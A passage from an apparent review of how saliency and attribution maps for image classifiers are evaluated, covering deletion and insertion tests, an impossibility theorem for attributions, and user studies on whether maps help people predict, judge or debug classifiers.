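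Deletion without retraining therefore correctly identifies which features this model uses, while ROAR correctly identifies which features in the data predict the label. The 12 "uninformative" numbers were likewise useful to the linear model of Hooker and colleagues, because they helped to cancel the shared disturbance.

A stricter design can close this gap. Suppose we label photographs by tossing a coin and put a small mark on those labelled heads. A classifier that is right about 95% of new photographs must be using the mark, because nothing else could raise its accuracy above 50%. A map that is dark over the mark is therefore wrong. A map that also highlights other areas may still be right, because the classifier may react slightly to them, as Kim and colleagues' network may have done with its patch of random pixels.

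Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. If a method misses a cue that decides the label by itself, there is little reason to trust it with weaker cues. But planted cues tend to be small, sharply bounded and sufficient by themselves, whereas an ordinary network may recognise a dog from fur, outline, colour and lawn together. A method that finds a planted watermark could still misjudge how much the fur and the lawn each contributed.

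### When the replacement changes the ranking

For an ordinary network, one can at least check whether a conclusion survives a change of replacement. Poolpol and colleagues did this with their classifier of breast MRI scans. They replaced patches with a value far below anything in the scans ("black"), a value far above ("white") or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes a transformer ignore a patch altogether. These are the deletion areas for some of their methods:

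| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients for the class. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over positions. With black patches, HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order, and no method did much better than random. Confidence spread evenly over the three classes would be 0.33 for each. The black patches seem to have ruined the classifier's predictions almost regardless of where they were placed.

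Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking because it leaves the other patches unaltered and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is stronger, since a biased test could also separate methods clearly. Attention masking can't be used on ordinary convolutional networks.

Which method scored best also depended on the test and on how much of the deletion curve was counted. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117) and Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). With only 116 test scans, these differences are within the margin of error.

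A larger difference appeared when the researchers made the comparison with plain attention fairer. Attention maps are the same for every class, so the researchers averaged each image's Grad-CAM maps over the three classes to remove class-specific information. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention. Much of its lead had come from class-specific information. That is a real advantage for explaining a particular diagnosis, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM is better in general at finding the regions that matter to the classifier.

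### What does beating a random order prove?

Many papers that apply a classifier to a practical problem now include a deletion test, often comparing the map's order only with a random one. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs and tested its maps on 200 photographs.

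| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

They conclude that the highlighted region, usually the hand, is the evidence the network relies on. Grad-CAM's order does perform far better than a random one, but a program that outlined the hand without using the network would probably do so too. So might a blob in the middle of the picture, if that is where most people hold up their hands. The random order also removes scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM's order removes a compact region, so part of the difference could come from the shape of the removed area.

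Better comparisons would keep the shape but remove the information about the network. Examples are the outline of the hand, the Grad-CAM map of a different photograph, and the output of an edge detector, which Hooker and colleagues used. If Grad-CAM beat the outline of the hand, its map would have to contain some information about which parts of the hand matter. Ahmed and Syfullah checked that their maps change when the network's weights are randomised. This makes it unlikely that the maps are just outlines, but it doesn't show that they rank the parts of the image correctly.

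Another of their results complicates the conclusion. When they dimmed each photograph according to its Grad-CAM map, so that mainly the highlighted region remained, the network's confidence fell by 54% on average. With Grad-CAM++, whose maps are tighter around the fingers, it fell by 97%. They infer that the network uses the whole hand and some of its surroundings, so the broader maps are more faithful. That is plausible, but confidence may also fall because dimmed photographs differ from those the network was trained on, and a tighter map dims more of the photograph.

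### Training on the test

If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, one could train a program to produce maps that score well on them. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learn to Rank* with a method called AHA. Sorting pixels by importance makes training difficult, because a slight change to a map usually leaves the order unchanged but occasionally changes it abruptly. They therefore replace the sort with a smooth approximation, in which a region can be partly removed, for example by 70%. The program learns to minimise the deletion area minus the insertion area.

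The method is therefore trained on an approximation of the main measures used to judge it. The test is still fair, because the researchers use different photographs for training and testing. But a good score shows that the training worked, and is little evidence that deletion and insertion were the right goals.

These are their results for a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, with TIS, a method that removes groups of patches, as the main rival:

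| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop in confidence | Share of images with increased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 45.6% |

The extra steps adjust the program to each test photograph, again using deletion and insertion. The last two columns come from dimming each photograph according to its map, as in the sign-language study. AHA was not trained on these measures, and TIS does better on them. On a second transformer, AHA with the extra steps had the smaller drop, but TIS increased confidence slightly more often. Schinagl and colleagues report that ROAD and a localisation test also favour AHA, which is better evidence than the deletion area alone.

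The program could learn to exploit weaknesses in the classifier by highlighting a few pixels whose removal might confuse it, even though they contain no evidence for the class. To discourage this, the training uses grids of whole regions, varies the size and position of the grid, and penalises isolated bright pixels. These measures also favour smooth maps, and the program starts from DINOv3, a large network already trained on other images. The neat outlines in its maps may therefore come partly from what DINOv3 had already learned about objects, much as the outlines in a segment map come from the segmenter.

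### A limit on what attributions can tell

Some conclusions would remain impossible to draw even if better tests eventually identified the best attribution method. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its importances sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of simpler models, its importances are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

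Suppose someone wants to use such an attribution to predict how the output would respond to a small change in a feature. The theorem shows that no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than guessing if the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks. For example, if a rule gives the answer "the output would rise" at least 90% of the time for every model where that is true, it will also give that answer at least 90% of the time for some models where it is false.

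An example with one pixel shows how this can happen. The pixel's value is 2 and the baseline is 0. The first model outputs half the pixel's value, so its output is 1. The second model's output equals the pixel's value up to 1.5, then falls by 1 for every further unit, so at 2 it is also 1. Completeness gives the pixel an importance of 1 in both models. But brightening the pixel to 2.1 raises the first model's output to 1.05 and lowers the second's to 0.9.

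The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If we knew that the model was linear, we could infer from an importance of 1 at a value of 2 that the output rises by 0.5 per unit. The theorem also describes the worst case, so we can't use it to estimate how often attributions mislead people about networks trained on photographs. And it doesn't cover a plain gradient, which lacks completeness but does show how tiny changes in the input affect the output.

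The theorem also doesn't limit what we can learn by running the model. Two queries, at 2 and 2.1, are enough to tell the two models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing it directly. For example, to find out whether a hospital's mark affects a model's diagnosis, one can paint the mark out of a thousand scans, add it to a thousand others, and count how often the diagnosis changes.

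Direct queries only show what happens for the changes that someone tried. Extending the result to other changes requires an assumption about how abruptly the output can vary. There are usually too many combinations of segments to test them all, but a saliency map can help choose which to test first.

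## Do these pictures help people predict or debug a classifier?

People are supposed to learn something from the maps, but deletion and randomisation tests don't involve people. A user study can measure whether people learn anything if it sets a task with a right answer and includes a group that sees no maps. The husky and wolf study of Ribeiro and colleagues had no such group. Later researchers asked people to predict a classifier's answers, judge whether those answers were right, or find a fault in the classifier. The results depended heavily on the task.

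### Predicting what the classifier will answer

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could see 12 similar ones and how the network had classified them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about, which could have given away the answer.

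Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. Showing the class scores of the examples made no significant difference.

The network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants couldn't have known this. They also overestimated the network, expecting it to be right in 67% of cases when it was right in 43%. When it made a mistake, they predicted its answer correctly less than half the time.

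The maps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 84% of these were things a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as its legs or outline, compared with 55% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast, which have no particular location. A viewer who knows that the legs matter would also need to know how far the score falls when they are hidden to predict the network's answer.

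In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study with 1,150 online participants and three classifiers. The first separated huskies from wolves by the background. The second separated two families of leaves that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The third was a ResNet-50 that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without any explanations. About 30 people tested each method on each task.

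One group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. This control tests whether a heatmap helps even if it isn't based on the classifier, perhaps by making people look more carefully. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
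|---|---|---|---|
| Control, unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the classifier's answers for huskies and wolves. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted about 82% of the answers correctly, compared with 62% for people without explanations. For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. Grad-CAM's coarse patches are probably precise enough to show a snowy background but not the veins of a leaf. No method helped with the foxes.

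Colin and colleagues found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. They suggest that knowing where to look isn't enough when both classes look much the same there. Deletion scores did not predict which maps were useful, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure on foxes either.

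This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. People without explanations predicted only about 60% of the answers for foxes, so the classifier may not have followed any rule simple enough to learn from 15 photographs. Explanations that try to show what matters as well as where don't always help either, since CRAFT's results were mixed.

Maps can also make people's predictions worse. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct labels. The workers had to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. Some also saw five maps of each photograph, made with three methods. In the better controlled of two experiments, separate groups saw the same 200 photographs. Workers with maps chose correctly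 63% of the time, compared with 73% for those without.

The loss was concentrated in two kinds of mistake. When the classifier had confused things that look alike, workers' accuracy fell from 84% to 66%. When the background had apparently misled the classifier, their accuracy fell from 59% to 41%, although maps ought to be most useful in these cases. The other four options were random ImageNet classes, so workers could often find the answer by asking which option looked most like the object or suited the scene. Maps may have distracted them from doing this. Seeing five maps at once may have lowered accuracy further, so the result is weaker evidence against showing a single map.

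### Judging whether the classifier is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the classifier's confidence. Others saw a map from a salient object detector that had no access to the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

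| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so users gained no clear benefit from a map that depended on the classifier. Similar photographs helped more than Grad-CAM. They could, for instance, show a user that birds of the predicted species have quite different colours from the one in the picture. Both extremal perturbation and similar photographs made people significantly less accurate with dog breeds.

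These percentages come from a deliberately difficult mixture in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of the wrong labels came from photographs the researchers had altered to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time, people shown only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. On dog breeds, the program reached 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps did worse. People shown similar photographs reached 82.9%, although similar photographs had lowered accuracy in the difficult mixture.

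A tendency to agree with the classifier could explain part of this reversal. People who saw explanations generally accepted more labels, except those who saw the salient object maps. Accepting more labels raises accuracy when most of them are right and lowers it when most are wrong, even if users understand the classifier no better. A team's accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't by itself show that an explanation helps people detect mistakes.

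Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, examined belief in wrong predictions directly. They ran 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation, but without the name of the class, and said whether they thought it was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

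| | Bird species | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Correct class chosen from four, when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Correct class chosen from four, when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who were shown explanations believed a classifier's wrong predictions about birds almost as often as its correct ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the classifier is mistaken, but their study can't establish this because it had no group without explanations. They argue that such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions, since the class names were missing, but people may tend to say that a computer is right even without an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues used comparison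 groups, so their study is better evidence that explanations increase agreement. On altered photographs of dogs, all of which the network mislabelled, both heatmaps and similar photographs shown as explanations tended to make people accept the mistakes.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it seems. When a classifier calls a sparrow a finch, a faithful map for "finch" should show what supported that answer, and it may well look convincing. Such a map can expose the mistake only if it highlights something implausible, such as a branch. But people also struggled to identify the classifier's own answer from the four maps. For birds, they did so 69% of the time when the classifier was right and 54% when it was wrong.

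Telling people the true class of each ImageNet photograph made them slightly worse at choosing among the Grad-CAM maps. Kim and colleagues suggest that the class names led people to prefer maps that covered the object neatly.

*HIVE* also tested classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are patches from training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this part of the study for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and for hiding the values that such classifiers use to weigh their prototypes. These objections are reasonable, but the Grad-CAM results don't depend on prototypes.

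### Finding faults

Maps helped most clearly in these studies in the husky task, where people who had not heard about the background shortcut learned to predict the output of a classifier that used it. But the conditions were favourable. The background fills much of the picture, and the classifier was wrong about half of the examples, so it obviously had a problem. Someone checking an accurate classifier would see few mistakes and might not know what to look for.

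In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a background shortcut and measured how well maps matched its known position. They also showed people gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated-gradients maps and asked whether they would recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Answers varied widely for the model with the shortcut. The researchers conclude that even when a method can reveal a shortcut, the people who use it may not make reliable decisions. One reason may be that users pay more attention to the predicted labels than to the maps. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people who used maps to debug models in Adebayo's research relied heavily on those labels.

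In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) distinguished between shortcuts that users already suspect and ones they don't. Explanations have often helped users confirm a suspected shortcut, but seem to work poorly for finding an unsuspected one. If a doctor suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital mark in the corner of its images, they can check that corner in many saliency maps. Without that suspicion, the doctor has to decide which of many bright patches is out of place, and may dismiss the corner as noise.

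In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier. Each fault made the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared, such as a small patch or a certain visual style. Even on pictures that contained the triggers, the 16 attribution methods they tested often failed to identify them. In practice, a user might not have a picture that contains the trigger, and an attribution map can't highlight it without one.

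Feature synthesis, a family of methods that includes feature visualisation, creates its own images, so it doesn't need an existing image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the triggers of 12 faults from images that nine such methods produced. Some methods helped, but none revealed all 12 faults. When a fault is unknown, synthetic images have the advantage that they can contain things nobody thought to include in the test data. This advantage doesn't appear in the experiments where people predicted a unit's response to photographs, in which natural examples worked better.

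### Maps and radiologists

In medicine, researchers have often compared maps with the judgement of specialists. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for signs that were small or had complicated shapes.

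This test measures localisation, not faithfulness. The results are a good reason not to use the maps to find the exact edge of a lesion, but they don't show whether doctors would make better diagnoses with the maps. Even good localisation may not help users much. For photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of only −0.12 to 0.22 between how well a map located the object and how accurately people judged the label. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either. Both studies tested mostly lay people on images of everyday objects or animals, so the relationship could be stronger for radiologists, who know what a lesion should look like.

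### Liking an explanation and performing better with it

Participants in *HIVE* were willing to give up some accuracy to keep explanations, even though the explanations had barely helped them recognise mistakes. On average, they said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

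They also overestimated their understanding. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.7 on average after reading about the method and 3.8 after finishing the task. The average fell to 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several said they had expected a better score, and nobody said they had expected a worse one.

Preference can also affect which methods researchers test. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose layer-wise relevance propagation over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred maps that follow object contours over maps made of superpixels. Their study does not show that contours helped people predict the network better.

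Researchers are still trying to make explanations easier to read. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heatmap with a line drawing. The program extracts lines from a photograph, favours those in regions that Grad-CAM marks as important, and adjusts the strokes until the drawing resembles the photograph and matches the predicted label. For a face that the classifier labels "disgusted", it might emphasise the wrinkles around the nose.

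In an experiment with the drawings, 176 people who had passed a screening test saw each picture for a fraction of a second (33 to 167 milliseconds in most trials) and chose one of six facial expressions. People did worst with Grad-CAM heatmaps on a blank background, and longer viewing didn't help. At 33 milliseconds, they recognised the expression better from the new sketches than from the original photographs. In interviews, 19 other people generally found heatmaps without the photograph unhelpful because they couldn't see anything meaningful in them.

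This agrees with Colin and colleagues that location alone is often too little information, but the two experiments measured different things. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's answers to new photographs, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked which expression a picture conveyed, which they acknowledge is not the same as understanding the AI. With more time, people did best with the original photograph, which contains no information about the classifier. A heatmap without a face is also bound to convey an expression badly, and users normally see the heatmap on top of the photograph. When the researchers used Grad-CAM to mask the less important parts of the photograph, people recognised the expressions much better than from the heatmap alone.

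Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether people were satisfied with the sketches or could use them to detect the classifier's mistakes. Detecting mistakes is an especially important test for this method because the program adjusts each drawing to resemble the predicted label. If the classifier wrongly calls a face "happy", the sketch could look happier than the face does. A user would then quickly and confidently recognise the wrong expression.
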